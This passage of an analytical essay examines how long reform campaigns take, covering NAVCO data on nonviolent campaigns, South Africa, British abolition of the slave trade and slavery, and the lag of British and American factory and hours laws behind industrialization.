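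The decline could also occur without any campaign's chance of winning changing, because campaigns against weak governments tend to win sooner, leaving mostly those against strong ones. This test does not rule out that explanation. Suppose half of all campaigns face a weak government and have a 45 percent chance of winning each year, and half face a strong one and have a 5 percent chance. In the first year, 25 percent of campaigns win. By the third year, most of the weak governments have fallen, and only 15 percent of the remaining campaigns win. By the tenth year, the figure is about 5 percent.

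Williamson found that mass participation and defections from the army or police, the two things he thought produced victory, became rarer as campaigns aged. The chance that a campaign had more than 100,000 participants fell by 2.8 percentage points with each additional year, and the chance of defections fell by 3.2 points. Of all nonviolent campaigns, 47 percent caused defections at some point, but among longer campaigns that had caused none in their first year, only 22 percent did so later. However, soldiers would also desert a weak government sooner than a strong one, so the same pattern could appear even if age did no harm.

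If age itself reduces a campaign's chance of winning, campaigners should put as much effort as possible into the first year or two. If a long campaign is only a sign of a strong government, they have less reason to rush.

### Why these campaigns look shorter than reform movements

The American campaign for women's suffrage took 51 years from its first national organizations to the Nineteenth Amendment, about 17 times as long as the average nonviolent campaign in NAVCO. Much of the gap exists because the two figures measure different things.

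A campaign to remove a ruler has a single target who can leave in a day. Fujimori fled to Japan in November 2000 and faxed his resignation to Congress. A campaign for a law, by contrast, must pass through every stage from agenda setting to implementation. Removing a ruler also doesn't guarantee the policies the protesters wanted, so a campaign coded as a success in NAVCO may be only the start of a reform.

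NAVCO's start dates also leave out preparation. Before the Philippine election of 1986, a citizens' group trained half a million volunteers to monitor the voting. When Ferdinand Marcos claimed victory anyway, a mass rally, a general strike and a military mutiny drove him out within weeks. The campaign would have gone very differently without the volunteers, but NAVCO would not count their training as its start because the training was not a mass protest.

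Kalin suggests that activists may benefit from building a broad base of support before they launch visible action. The longer a movement spends doing this, the more of its work NAVCO leaves out. If a movement organized for five years and then won within six months of launching visible action, NAVCO would record only the six months.

The end date can also split a long struggle into separate campaigns. If crowds fall below 1,000 and return years later, NAVCO can record a failed campaign followed by a new one, and neither includes the years in between.

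NAVCO excludes women's suffrage because it was not a maximalist campaign, but its starting rule can still be applied to the movement. More than 8,000 people marched in Washington in March 1913, so under that rule the campaign would have begun by then at the latest, about seven years before victory. The suffragists' campaign-to-law time, the reform measure closest to a NAVCO duration, is also about seven years. Their organization-to-law time includes decades that NAVCO would have left out.

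### South Africa: 82 years or ten?

South Africa's struggle for majority rule is a good test because it includes a nonviolent campaign that failed and one that succeeded. The end point in this table is the April 1994 election, the first in which Black South Africans could vote on equal terms.

| Possible starting point | Year | Years to majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| Founding of the African National Congress (ANC) | 1912 | 82 |
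| Election of the National Party, which introduced apartheid | 1948 | 46 |
| Defiance Campaign | 1952 | 42 |
| Founding of the United Democratic Front | 1983 | 11 |
| Start of the winning campaign in NAVCO | 1984 | 10 |

For its first four decades the ANC, the main organization representing Black South Africans, relied mostly on lobbying and other legal methods. In 1952 it joined other groups in the Defiance Campaign, in which volunteers broke apartheid laws, burned the passbooks that Black people had to carry, and went to jail instead of paying fines. The government responded with mass arrests, and the ANC called off the campaign in 1953, though boycotts and strikes continued.

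In 1960 police at Sharpeville killed nearly 70 people at a protest organized by the Pan-Africanist Congress, a rival of the ANC, and the government banned both organizations. The ANC then formed an armed wing. NAVCO therefore dates the nonviolent campaign from 1952 to 1961 and counts it as a failure.

The United Democratic Front brought together hundreds of community groups, churches, student bodies and unions in 1983 to oppose a new constitution that still excluded the Black majority from Parliament. NAVCO dates the second campaign from 1984, when protest in the Black townships turned into a lasting revolt. That is only a year later, but it leaves out the local organizing that had made the Front possible.

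In the Harvard Gazette interview, Chenoweth emphasized a boycott of white-owned businesses. Organizers first made sure that the townships had enough food and other necessities, and even arranged for Christmas gifts. After several months, the business owners were in crisis and demanded that the government act. F. W. de Klerk replaced P. W. Botha as president in 1989 and lifted the ban on the ANC in 1990. Dating success to 1990 would shorten the second campaign from ten years to six.

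NAVCO's two campaigns lasted nine and ten years, an average of 9.5. Together they cover only 19 of the 42 years between the start of the Defiance Campaign and majority rule. The 23 years between them, from 1961 to 1984, included the armed struggle, long prison terms for Nelson Mandela and other leaders, and the organizing that prepared the way for the 1980s.

Williamson admits that his theory doesn't explain South Africa's second campaign, which his model predicted would fail. Participation grew over the campaign's ten years, whereas most nonviolent campaigns stagnate or lose members. International sanctions, a larger ANC and a stronger bargaining position after decades of guerrilla resistance also helped. The campaign won without defections from the army or police. Long nonviolent campaigns can therefore win, at least if they keep gaining support, but South Africa is one of only four cases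 in his data.

### The failures nobody recorded

Survivorship bias may affect NAVCO as well. A peaceful movement that police break up in its first month may leave little trace compared with one that brings down a government. Violent failures are easier to find because wars leave casualties and attract reporters. Chenoweth and Stephan discuss this problem. They checked their list against several sources and asked experts to suggest missing failures. They also argued that the records omit many violent campaigns that were defeated early.

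In 2015 the political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq reported 13 South American cases missing from the dataset. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth replied in 2016 that the first version had omitted some cases, as first versions commonly do, but that Lehoucq might have used different rules for including them.

Dworschak's *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (2023) is the most detailed test of the problem. He first reran the book's eight main statistical models and reproduced the published numbers. But in three of the models, the effect of nonviolence was not statistically significant on its own. The book had marked it as significant because it was significant when combined with the number of participants.

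He then took the most comprehensive model in which the effect was still significant. It covers 134 campaigns, because the others lacked some of the necessary data. He added between one and five failures at a time, drawn from 28 real nonviolent failures that the model had left out, and used statistical estimates to fill the gaps in their data. He ran the model 10,000 times for each number of added failures. With one added failure, most runs no longer gave a significant result, even at the lenient 10 percent level. Dworschak concluded that adding one such campaign may, on average, overturn the book's main findings.

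"Overturn" here means that the advantage of nonviolence is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, not that violence works better. The original result was already close to the limit for statistical significance, at a level of about 7 percent, so a small change could make it insignificant. Among the 134 campaigns, 29 of 50 nonviolent ones succeeded (58 percent), against 23 of 84 violent ones (27 percent). One more nonviolent failure would lower the 58 percent to 57. It would take about 56 unrecorded nonviolent failures to make the two success rates equal, though these rates don't account for other differences between the campaigns.

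The result also depends on how the model treats campaign size. Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolence works largely because it attracts more people, so a model that holds the number of participants constant may remove part of nonviolence's effect. When Dworschak left participation out of the same model, the result held with up to 17 added failures. In a version with more controls, it held with seven. But size may also affect whether a movement chooses nonviolence, and he found that the results without participation were vulnerable to that kind of error. His evidence makes the book's statistical case for nonviolence much less certain, but it doesn't show that nonviolent and violent campaigns succeed equally often.

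Adding the failed campaigns missing from the records would lower the average length of nonviolent campaigns, since governments probably crushed most of them early. The durations of successful campaigns would stay the same, but the estimated chance of a new campaign winning quickly would fall. If 30 of 100 recorded campaigns won within a year and the records omitted 20 that collapsed in that time, the true share of first-year winners would be 25 percent instead of 30.

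## Why did British abolition take from 1787 to 1833?

British campaigners took almost 20 years to outlaw the slave trade, the shipping of captive Africans to the Americas, and another 26 to outlaw slavery itself in most of the empire. For more than half of those 46 years, they ran little or no public campaign. Sociologists have studied their movement closely because it was possibly the first full-fledged social movement and became a model for later ones, as Huzzey notes in *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning*.

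### Petitions and a promise, 1787–1792

Quakers sent Parliament its first petition against the slave trade in 1783. In May 1787, twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed the Society for the Abolition of the Slave Trade in London. They wrote to about 130 contacts around the country, many of them fellow Quakers or business associates (Jones, 1998, *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery*). They campaigned only against the trade, and in 1788 they publicly denied that emancipation, the freeing of people already enslaved, was any part of their plan. Some supporters expected that planters who could no longer buy replacements would have to treat their enslaved workers better. Ending the trade was an easier goal than emancipation, but it would leave slavery legal.

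Abolitionists in Manchester did much to turn this lobby into a mass campaign. At the end of 1787 they decided to petition the House of Commons, advertised their decision in newspapers across Britain and asked the mayors of other towns to follow. According to Understanding Slavery Initiative's *Campaigning against Slavery*, a petition from Manchester carried 10,639 signatures, more than a fifth of the town's population. The Commons received about 200 petitions in 1788, and over half asked for the abolition of the slave trade. Global Nonviolent Action Database's *British citizens campaign for the abolition of the slave trade, 1787-1807* puts the year's signatures at 60,000 to 100,000.

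The government responded with an inquiry, and the London committee stopped encouraging public protest while it gathered evidence. The only law to come out of the 1788 campaign was Dolben's Act, which limited the number of captives a ship could carry based on its tonnage. Sir William Dolben proposed it after inspecting a slave ship in dock. The committee did not actively support it because it wanted to end the trade, not regulate it. Regulation may also have satisfied some supporters. Wakefield petitioned in 1788 for regulation first and abolition in due time, and did not petition again in 1792.

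William Wilberforce, who led the cause in Parliament, lost his first motion to abolish the slave trade in April 1791. Many campaigners then gave up sugar grown by enslaved workers. Thomas Clarkson, the society's travelling organizer, thought 300,000 people had joined the boycott. Jones argues that its main effect was to recruit petition signatures. In early 1792 the Commons received 519 petitions against the trade, with about 390,000 signatures.

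On April 2, 1792, Wilberforce moved again to abolish the slave trade. Henry Dundas, the home secretary, proposed inserting the word "gradually," and members agreed by 193 votes to 125. The Commons then resolved by a large majority that the trade ought gradually to end, and later that month it chose January 1, 1796, as the date. But the House of Lords insisted on hearing its own evidence, heard witnesses for six days and stopped in June without voting. The abolitionists had completed the agenda stage and most of the content stage in five years, but passage took another 15.

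### The stall, 1792–1804

The Commons came close to abolishing the trade several times during those years. The votes below are from Mullen's *Henry Dundas* (2021), except the 1806 vote, which is from Jones.

| Year | Question before the Commons | For | Against | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1791 | Abolition | 88 | 163 | 35% |
| 1792 | Gradual abolition | 230 | 85 | 73% |
| 1794 | Ban on supplying foreign colonies | 56 | 38 | 60% |
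| 1795 | Abolition (vote on whether to adjourn) | 61 | 78 | 44% |
| 1796 | Abolition | 70 | 74 | 49% |
| 1805 | Abolition | 70 | 77 | 48% |
| 1806 | Ban on supplying foreign territories | 35 | 13 | 73% |

Events abroad had made abolition harder to win. In August 1791 enslaved people rose in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, and in February 1793 revolutionary France declared war on Britain. Opponents could now call abolition a French idea and treat petitioning as a cover for subversion. The government also used the trade itself, buying about 13,400 enslaved people between 1795 and 1808 for the army's West India regiments, which defended the sugar islands against France.

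Planters and merchants with Caribbean interests were a strong lobby. Mullen cites counts of about 60 members of the Commons with West Indian connections in the 1790s, against about 30 committed abolitionists. In 1792–93 the lobby spent over £2,000 defending the slave trade, twice what the abolitionists spent.

Even so, the 1796 bill failed by only four votes. Wilberforce complained that ten or twelve members who had previously offered support, more than enough to pass it, were away at their country houses or at the opera. The Lords might still have blocked the bill, as they had blocked abolition in 1792 and the narrower ban in 1794. If they had passed it, the campaign against the trade would have taken nine years instead of 20. Since better attendance on one evening could have cut the campaign by more than half, its actual length is a poor guide to how long such a reform needs.

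Historians disagree about how much Dundas was to blame for the delay. His biographer Michael Fry credits him with helping abolition become law through a compromise. Tom Devine argues that ending the trade in the 1790s was "well-nigh impossible" whatever Dundas did. Mullen replies that Dundas made any abolition depend on the consent of the colonial assemblies, which slaveholders controlled, and that he negotiated privately with their lobby from April 1792.

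The case that Dundas delayed abolition is stronger for 1796 than for 1792. Jamaica's agent in London thought that an unamended motion would have lost in 1792, and Wilberforce agreed that no abolition bill could then have passed the Lords. But in 1796 Dundas spoke against the bill, and twelve Scottish members allied with him voted against it, three times the margin of defeat.

In 1797 the Commons left the matter to the colonial assemblies, asking them to improve conditions so that the slave trade would eventually become unnecessary. When the government asked for progress reports in 1804, only Barbados had attempted even token legislation. By Mullen's count, British ships carried more than 583,000 Africans into slavery from 1793 until the trade ended.

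Wilberforce kept bringing motions, but the London committee did not meet for seven years. Under Gamson's rules, five years of inactivity would have ended the challenge, but the society would still have counted as a winner because the 1807 act came within 15 years of the challenge's end.

### A quiet victory, 1804–1807

The committee met again in May 1804, a week before Wilberforce introduced a new bill. The Commons passed it, but the cabinet agreed to postpone the matter until the next year, when the Commons rejected abolition by seven votes. Opponents still called the cause a remnant of Jacobinism, the radical politics of revolutionary France. The committee planned a public meeting in March 1805 but dropped the idea within two weeks. A year later it asked trusted supporters to write individually to their members of Parliament and to avoid any sign of prompting.

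The abolitionists then tried a smaller measure. In August 1805 Wilberforce persuaded the prime minister, William Pitt, to restrict the trade to foreign colonies by royal order, which did not need a vote. A bill passed on May 23, 1806 went further and stopped British traders from importing captives into foreign territories, according to UK Parliament's *Petition against the Foreign Slave Trade Abolition Bill*.

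The bill looked like a war measure. Few members could defend supplying labor to an enemy's plantations, and the abolitionists kept quiet about how much of the trade it would end. By Jones's account, these steps outlawed about two-thirds of it. Only 48 members voted on the bill's third reading in the Commons, and the West Indian lobby understood its importance too late. After it passed, members who opposed total abolition had much less to defend.

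The government had changed as well. Pitt's cabinets had never agreed on abolition, but he died in January 1806, and his successor, Lord Grenville, supported it. Abolition became an issue in several constituencies at that autumn's election. In 1807 Grenville himself introduced the bill in the Lords, where earlier measures had stalled. It received royal assent on March 25.

The penalties in the 1807 act were too weak to deter slave traders. A later edition of Clarkson's *The History of the Rise* credits an 1811 act with deterring them by making the trade a felony punishable by transportation to a penal colony.

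### Why slavery needed a second campaign

More than 700,000 people were still enslaved in the British West Indies at the start of 1808. Taylor (2020), in *The West India Interest and the Parliamentary Defence of Slavery, 1823-33*, calls the movement "moribund" for much of the next 15 years. In 1814, however, abolitionists raised an unprecedented number of petitions against a peace treaty that allowed France to continue its slave trade for five years. Huzzey points out that this was the safest form of abolitionism, because even British slaveholders could support a demand aimed at France.

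Organized opposition to slavery itself began in 1823 with a new society whose full name limited its aim to "Mitigation and Gradual Abolition." That May, Thomas Fowell Buxton, Wilberforce's successor in the Commons, proposed gradual abolition, but George Canning, the foreign secretary, persuaded members to adopt vaguer resolutions instead. The following year the government imposed reforms on Trinidad, but West Indian planters had drafted them and knew the reforms would not reduce output. Parliament had again accepted gradual change in principle and let slaveholders set the pace.

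Local campaigners also lowered their demands to keep support broad. In Plymouth, a port in southwest England, a public meeting in 1823 petitioned for gradual abolition, but the request for a meeting in 1826 mentioned only the "mitigation" of slavery. The abolitionists made few if any gains in that year's general election.

Campaigners increasingly concluded that gradual measures would never end slavery, and around 1830 the national society began calling for immediate emancipation. In 1831 George Stephen and other younger activists, impatient with the society's caution, founded the Agency Committee, which sent paid lecturers around the country. The Tory party had split in 1829 over letting Catholics sit in Parliament, and in late 1830 the Whigs, who were friendlier to emancipation than the Tories, took office. But they put the reform of Parliament first.

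At Christmas 1831 an uprising began in Jamaica that eventually involved about 60,000 enslaved people. The colonial authorities crushed it, but Taylor writes that it made ministers fear losing the Caribbean to civil war unless they ended slavery. In 1832 Parliament passed the Reform Act, which abolished many "rotten boroughs," constituencies with so few voters that a patron could choose the member. The West Indian lobby lost dozens of allies as a result. Before the election that winter, Stephen and his fellow abolitionists had persuaded hundreds of candidates to pledge support for emancipation. Taylor considers the House that met in 1833 the first with a majority for abolishing slavery, and the Slavery Abolition Act became law within seven months.

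### What the slaveholders received

The 1833 act granted slaveholders £20 million, roughly 40 percent of the British government's annual spending at the time, and gave the people they had enslaved no compensation. John Gladstone, a merchant and the father of the future prime minister, received £105,781, about 0.5 percent of the total, according to *William Gladstone and the Question of Slavery, 1832–33* (2023).

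The planters had wanted compensation for decades. Jamaica's assembly resolved in 1788 to seek it if Parliament ended the slave trade, and the West Indian lobby repeated the demand in 1792. Dundas's plan that year would have covered merchants' losses, but Pitt removed the provision before the bill went to the Lords.

The 1833 payment to slave owners probably made the act easier to pass, since the Reform Act had changed the Commons but not the membership of the Lords. But the lack of a payment can't have been the only earlier obstacle, because in 1823 the government was not offering to end slavery even with compensation, and most MPs were not pressing it to.

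The act also gave the planters more labor. From August 1834 it turned most enslaved people into "apprentices," who had to keep working for their former owners without wages for most of the week. Apprenticeship was to last six years, but a later decision cut it to four, according to the Trollope Society's *Parliament passes a bill to abolish slavery in the British empire*. Jones attributes its early end, in 1838, largely to provincial abolitionists, who kept campaigning after the 1833 law and pushed Parliament further than it wanted to go.

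### Counting the years

The table applies the four measures to both laws. For the slave trade, condition-to-law time starts with John Hawkins's 1562 voyage to West Africa, which Huzzey says pioneered the English trade. For slavery, it starts with the English settlement of Barbados in 1627.

| Measure | Slave trade | Slavery |
|---|---|---|
| Condition-to-law | 1562–1807: 245 years | 1627–1833: 206 years |
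| Organization-to-law | 1787–1807: 20 years | 1823–1833: 10 years |
| Campaign-to-law | 1804–1807: 3 years | 1831–1833: 2 years |
| Law-to-enforcement | 1807–1811: 4 years | 1833–1838: 5 years |

Some of these starting dates are open to dispute. After 1804 the committee avoided mass protest, so a strict reader would date the last mass campaign against the trade from the sugar boycott of 1791 and count 16 years instead of three. The ten-year count for slavery also makes emancipation look quicker than it was, because the campaigners of 1823 inherited petitioning methods, Quaker networks and some veteran leaders from the earlier campaign, and benefited from national pride in having ended the trade. Counting from 1787 gives 46 years to the 1833 act and 51 to the end of apprenticeship.

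The British abolition movement spent more of the 46 years from 1787 to 1833 waiting or dormant than campaigning. Campaigners were active for 18 years, from 1787 to 1792, 1804 to 1807 and 1823 to 1833. The movement stalled for the other 28, from 1792 to 1804 and 1807 to 1823. If Wilberforce's near misses up to 1796 count as active campaigning, the split is 22 active years and 24 stalled.

### Which explanations fit which dates?

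Eric Williams gave the best-known economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). *The Abolition debate* (Stabroek News, 2013) summarizes his argument that the slave trade had supplied capital for the Industrial Revolution, but the British slave system began to decline in the 1770s. In Williams's account, abolition came when slavery was no longer worth defending, and the abolitionists played a minor part.

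Economic decline is a poor explanation for the abolition of the slave trade in 1807. In *Econocide* (1977), Drescher argued that British slavery was then at the height of its potential, and that public pressure forced the government to act against the country's economic interests. Mullen reports that the 1790s were boom years for sugar and that historians now almost universally date the West Indian decline to the nineteenth century. A later decline may have helped in 1833 by making planters readier to accept compensation, but a gradual trend can't explain why the law came in that year rather than in 1828 or 1838. Economic interest better explains why abolition stalled in the 1790s, when sugar was profitable and the trade's defenders had a great deal to lose.

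Drescher's explanation, popular mobilization, fits 1792 best. Support in the Commons rose from 35 to 73 percent in a year, and the main new developments that year were the boycott and the 519 petitions, although the word "gradually" also drew in members who would have rejected an immediate ban. Mobilization does not explain why so much support produced no law. Part of the reason is the House of Lords, whose members did not depend on voters.

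Drescher has also argued that public opinion played an active part in 1806 and 1807. Jones accepts that abolition was an election issue in places such as Yorkshire, but his evidence suggests there was no general mobilization. The committee was discouraging public meetings at the time, and a loud campaign might have alerted the West Indian lobby to the importance of the 1806 bill. The earlier petitions had probably shown politicians that the cause had wide support, but the final passage depended more on tactics, a war and a new prime minister. The case that mobilization mattered is stronger for 1833, because Methodist and other congregations petitioned in large numbers and voters extracted pledges from candidates.

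Resistance by enslaved people helps explain the timing of the delay in the 1790s and of the 1833 law, but not of the 1807 act. The Saint-Domingue uprising forced Wilberforce to postpone his motion in 1792. Clarkson argued that abolition would prevent similar revolts in British colonies, but opponents used the uprising as a warning against any change. When rebels devastated Grenada in 1795, the government lent £1.5 million to restart the island's slave-based economy. The Jamaican rebellion instead hastened abolition because many ministers had come to see slavery itself as the danger.

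Parliamentary reform is a good explanation for the abolition of slavery in 1833, though not for the end of the slave trade in 1807, which came before reform. Abolitionists gained almost nothing when they campaigned in the 1826 election, but won a majority after the electoral rules changed. Reform itself depended on the Whigs taking office after the Tories split over Catholic emancipation, an issue unrelated to slavery.

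King's Collections' *Emancipation* attributes the 1833 act to a combination of public opinion, the Jamaican revolt, the Reform Act and the election that followed. All four came together within about two years, so we can't tell from the British case alone whether any three would have been enough. The reformed Parliament also passed a major Factory Act in 1833, which suggests its new membership affected more than slavery policy.

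## How long did labor law lag behind industrialization?

Richard Arkwright opened the first water-powered cotton mill at Cromford, England, in 1771, and Parliament passed its first factory law with paid inspectors in 1833, 62 years later. In the United States, Samuel Slater began spinning cotton by water power in Rhode Island in 1790, and Congress did not limit working hours across private industry until 1938, 148 years later. Both lags are shorter when measured from the start of organized campaigns, but the American lag is still much longer than the British one.

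### Why the early factory acts failed

In 1784 a fever broke out in the cotton works at Radcliffe, near Manchester, and the county's magistrates asked local doctors to investigate. The doctors could not find its origin, but they thought that crowding and long hours had made it worse. They recommended shorter days, above all for children under 14. The magistrates then resolved not to let parishes apprentice pauper children to mills that worked them at night or for more than ten hours a day. Hutchins and Harrison (1911), in *A History Of Factory Legislation*, think this was the earliest attempt by any public body to limit children's hours. The resolution came 63 years before Parliament enacted a ten-hour day.

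Sir Robert Peel, a cotton manufacturer and father of the future prime minister, got the first factory act through Parliament in 1802 almost unopposed. He said he had found gross mismanagement in his own mills and had no time to fix it himself. The act limited apprentices to 12 hours of work a day and phased out their night work. It required magistrates to appoint two visitors, one of them a clergyman, to inspect the mills.

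According to Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, a House of Lords committee documented in 1819 how poorly the act had worked. Magistrates in many counties appointed visitors at first, but appointments tailed off and the visitors rarely reported. Mill owners increasingly failed to register, though Peel still did. The act also protected a shrinking share of child workers. Water-powered mills in remote valleys had needed apprentices, but steam let owners build in towns, where they could hire children who lived with their parents. Magistrates had no authority over these children's hours.

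Robert Owen, who had cut the working day at his own Scottish mill, drafted a much stronger bill in 1815. He complained that its opponents used up two sessions of Parliament arguing over whether 14 or 15 hours a day in hot rooms harmed young children. The act that passed in 1819 kept little of his draft.

| | Owen's draft | 1819 act |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 10 | 9 |
| Longest day, without meals | 10½ hours, for those under 18 | 12 hours, for those under 16 |
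| Mills covered | Cotton, wool, flax and others with at least 20 workers | Cotton only |
| Enforcement | Paid, qualified inspectors | Local magistrates |

Two more acts, in 1825 and 1831, barred mill owners and their close relatives from hearing cases as magistrates. But enforcement still depended on informers, who received half the fine. Outsiders had no right to enter a mill, so only someone who worked there could inform. Witnesses told a Commons committee in 1832 that anyone who testified against his master could not find another job in the district. Many workers were also employers themselves, and so had a stake in the system. Hutchins and Harrison cite a count of 70 Lancashire mills in which adult workers, rather than the owners, employed about half of those under 18.

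### The short-time committees and the act of 1833

In the autumn of 1830 Richard Oastler, a Yorkshire Tory who had supported the abolition of West Indian slavery, began publishing letters in a Leeds newspaper about "Yorkshire Slavery," his term for child labor in the woollen mills. Yorkshire workers formed short-time committees, local groups that pressed for a ten-hour day, and Lancashire workers revived older ones. In April 1832 more than 12,000 people met at York to support a ten-hour bill, many after walking through a day and a night of rain.

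The Reform Act of 1832, which gave the abolitionists their majority, did much less for the factory workers. In the election that followed, Michael Sadler, the Tory who had introduced their bill, lost in Leeds to Thomas Macaulay, who opposed regulating adults' hours. Lord Ashley, later the Earl of Shaftesbury, took over the bill, and the government appointed a commission to investigate. The committees refused to give it evidence because they expected it to side with the mill owners. To their surprise, the commission recommended a law, though it was different from the bill they supported.

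The 1833 act barred children under nine from most textile mills. After a phase-in, it limited those under 13 to 48 hours a week, and those under 18 to 69. The committees had wanted a ten-hour day for everyone under 18, partly because this would also have shortened the day of adult spinners, who could not work without young assistants. The act instead let mills employ two sets of children in shifts and keep adults working for up to 16 hours.

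The act also created four salaried inspectors, who could enter any mill, question witnesses, make binding rules and punish offenders. Manufacturers had proposed inspection, many because they wanted competitors to keep the same hours they did. The workers' leaders ridiculed the inspectors as political appointees, but by 1836 they had begun to see the benefits of inspection. When a minister proposed that year to let 12-year-olds work full time, the leaders sent mass petitions against the bill. The bill passed its main vote by only two votes, and he withdrew it.

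UK Parliament reports that there were about 4,000 mills and that owners widely evaded the act. Each of the four inspectors therefore had about 1,000 mills and, at four visits every working day, would have needed most of a year to see them all once. Enforcement improved with time. Martin's *Leonard Horner* credits Horner, an inspector from 1833 to 1859, and his colleagues with making the system work and laying the foundation for later acts.

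### Ten hours in law but not in the mills

The ten-hour bill failed by ten votes in 1846 and passed in 1847, after the Radical manufacturer John Fielden reintroduced it. By then a slump had reduced hours at many mills, and many Tory landowners resented the manufacturers for helping to end the Corn Laws, the tariffs that had protected British grain. The act limited women and workers under 18 to ten hours a day.

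Mill owners soon found a way around the ten-hour law. According to Spartacus Educational's *1850 Factory Act*, which quotes a former factory inspector, the law did not specify which ten hours between 5:30 in the morning and 8:30 at night counted as the working day. Owners used relays, sending protected workers home and calling them back through the day, which kept the mill running for up to 15 hours and made violations very hard to detect. The home secretary had told the inspectors in 1845 that relays were illegal, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. But in early 1850 the Court of Exchequer ruled for the owners.

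Parliament reached a compromise that year. According to the Peel Web, protected workers could work only between six in the morning and six in the evening, with an hour and a half for meals, so owners lost the relays but gained half an hour of labor a day. The compromise did not cover children, and mills could still use them in relays to help the men after the women had gone home. An act of 1853 ended this practice. *The Industrial Revolution* treats the result as the achievement of the program Owen had proposed in 1815, 38 years earlier.

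### Engels' pause

Over the same decades, British workers gained little from the growth of industry. Allen (2009) calculates in *Engels' pause* that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. He named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845, just as the period was ending.

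In Allen's model, new machinery raised the demand for capital, which increased profits. Owners saved and invested much of those profits, and once there was enough capital to match the new technology, wages began to rise with productivity. If he is right, the first effective factory act came near the end of the pause in wage growth, and wages would have recovered without it.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the size of the pause. He estimates that output per worker grew by about 39 percent between 1780 and 1840. He also argues that Allen used the wrong prices to calculate labor's share of national income. Comparing wages with the cost of food, rent and other necessities is the right way to measure a worker's standard of living, but calculating labor's share requires the prices of everything the country produced, including cotton goods, which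 were quickly becoming cheaper. With that change, labor's share rose from about 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860, whereas Allen had it falling to 44 percent.

Crafts cites even more favorable estimates by Gregory Clark, and by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, in which real wages rose by 46.5 and 35 percent respectively between 1780 and 1840. Neither Allen nor Crafts finds Clark's wage figures more convincing than the older ones. Even by Crafts's account, workers' real earnings rose by less than 12 percent in the 50 years after 1770. He attributes this slow rise mainly to slow productivity growth and warns economists against using the period as a precedent for AI taking income from workers.

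The dispute affects the claim that workers waited 60 years to benefit from industrialization more than it affects the lag in labor law. The factory acts dealt with hours and child labor, and a child could work 14 hours a day in a mill whether or not average wages were rising.

### American hours fell before the law did

American workers demanded shorter hours before they worked in factories. Philadelphia carpenters struck for a ten-hour day in 1791 and lost, according to the economic historian Robert Whaples. A broader ten-hour movement began in the 1820s, and in 1835 Philadelphia's workers held what University of Maryland Libraries' *The Eight-Hour Day* calls the country's first city-wide general strike. In 1840, President Martin Van Buren ordered a ten-hour day for manual workers on the federal payroll.

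From 1845, women in the textile mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, who worked about 74 hours a week, petitioned the state legislature to limit working hours. The legislature held an inquiry but passed no limit. New Hampshire enacted a ten-hour day in 1847, the year of the British act, but exempted anyone who signed a contract for longer hours. Many employers then made signing a condition of keeping the job. *Ten-Hour Day Movement* reports that seven states passed ten-hour laws in this period, but that the laws did little to change most workers' hours. Eight states adopted eight-hour laws in the 1860s with the same exemption.

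Massachusetts passed the first enforceable hours law in 1874. It covered only women and took full effect by 1879. Atack and Bateman (1990) found in *How Long Was the Workday in 1880?* that the average day in American manufacturing in 1880 was almost exactly ten hours. Most men therefore reached the ten-hour day without an enforceable law. Whaples reports that more than 80 percent of economic historians in a survey credited economic growth and higher wages as the main cause of shorter hours before the Depression. About two-thirds rejected the idea that unions were the main cause.

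The date of a labor law can greatly overstate how long most workers waited for better conditions. It is a better guide for the workers who fared worst in the labor market, such as blast furnace workers in the steel industry, who still worked about 84 hours a week in 1919.

National labor organizations at first made little use of legislation. Garment cutters in Philadelphia founded the Knights of Labor in 1869 as a secret society, and by 1886 it had hundreds of thousands of members. That May, workers across the country struck for an eight-hour day, although the Knights' leader, Terence Powderly, tried to stop them. Whaples cites an estimate that the strikes shortened the workweek for about 200,000 people. But a bomb thrown at police during a rally in Chicago's Haymarket Square turned much of the public against the movement, and the Knights declined.

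Samuel Gompers and other craft union leaders founded the American Federation of Labor (AFL) that December. The AFL preferred to win shorter hours from employers through strikes and contracts, one industry at a time. Nearly 100,000 workers gained the eight-hour day in 1890 after the carpenters struck. Gompers distrusted government, partly because the courts often ruled against unions.

### What the Supreme Court would allow

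In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a ten-hour limit for bakers by five votes to four. The majority held that the Constitution protected a worker's freedom to agree to longer hours. Three years later, in *Muller v. Oregon*, the Court upheld a ten-hour limit for women after the lawyer Louis Brandeis and the reformer Josephine Goldmark submitted evidence that long hours damaged health. The judges thought women needed special protection because they could not bargain with employers as equals. In 1917 the Court upheld an Oregon law that required overtime pay for men.

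States passed many maximum-hours laws after *Muller*, but the laws covered few people. According to Whaples, 26 percent of states had such a law in 1900 and 84 percent had one in 1930. Over the same period, the share of employees covered rose from 4 percent to only 12 percent.

The Court also blocked Congress. Grossman's *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938* recounts that the Court struck down a federal child labor law by one vote in 1918. It voided a minimum wage for women in the District of Columbia in 1923, and as late as 1936 it voided New York's. The New York case involved Joseph Tipaldo, a Brooklyn laundry manager who had paid nine women $10 a week, then made them hand back the difference when the state ordered him to pay $14.88. The ruling in his favor was so unpopular that even former president Herbert Hoover criticized it.

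### From the strikes of 1933 to the law of 1938

By 1933 about a quarter of American workers were unemployed. The Senate voted 53 to 30 for a 30-hour week, which supporters hoped would spread the available work. President Franklin Roosevelt instead backed the National Industrial Recovery Act. Section 7(a) of that law promised workers the right to organize and bargain collectively, but many employers ignored it.

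The number of workers who went on strike rose from roughly 320,000 in 1932 to about 1.2 million in 1933 and nearly 1.5 million in 1934. Dockworkers on the Pacific coast, truck drivers in Minneapolis and auto-parts workers in Toledo won union recognition or better terms after violent clashes. A national textile strike in September 1934 failed.

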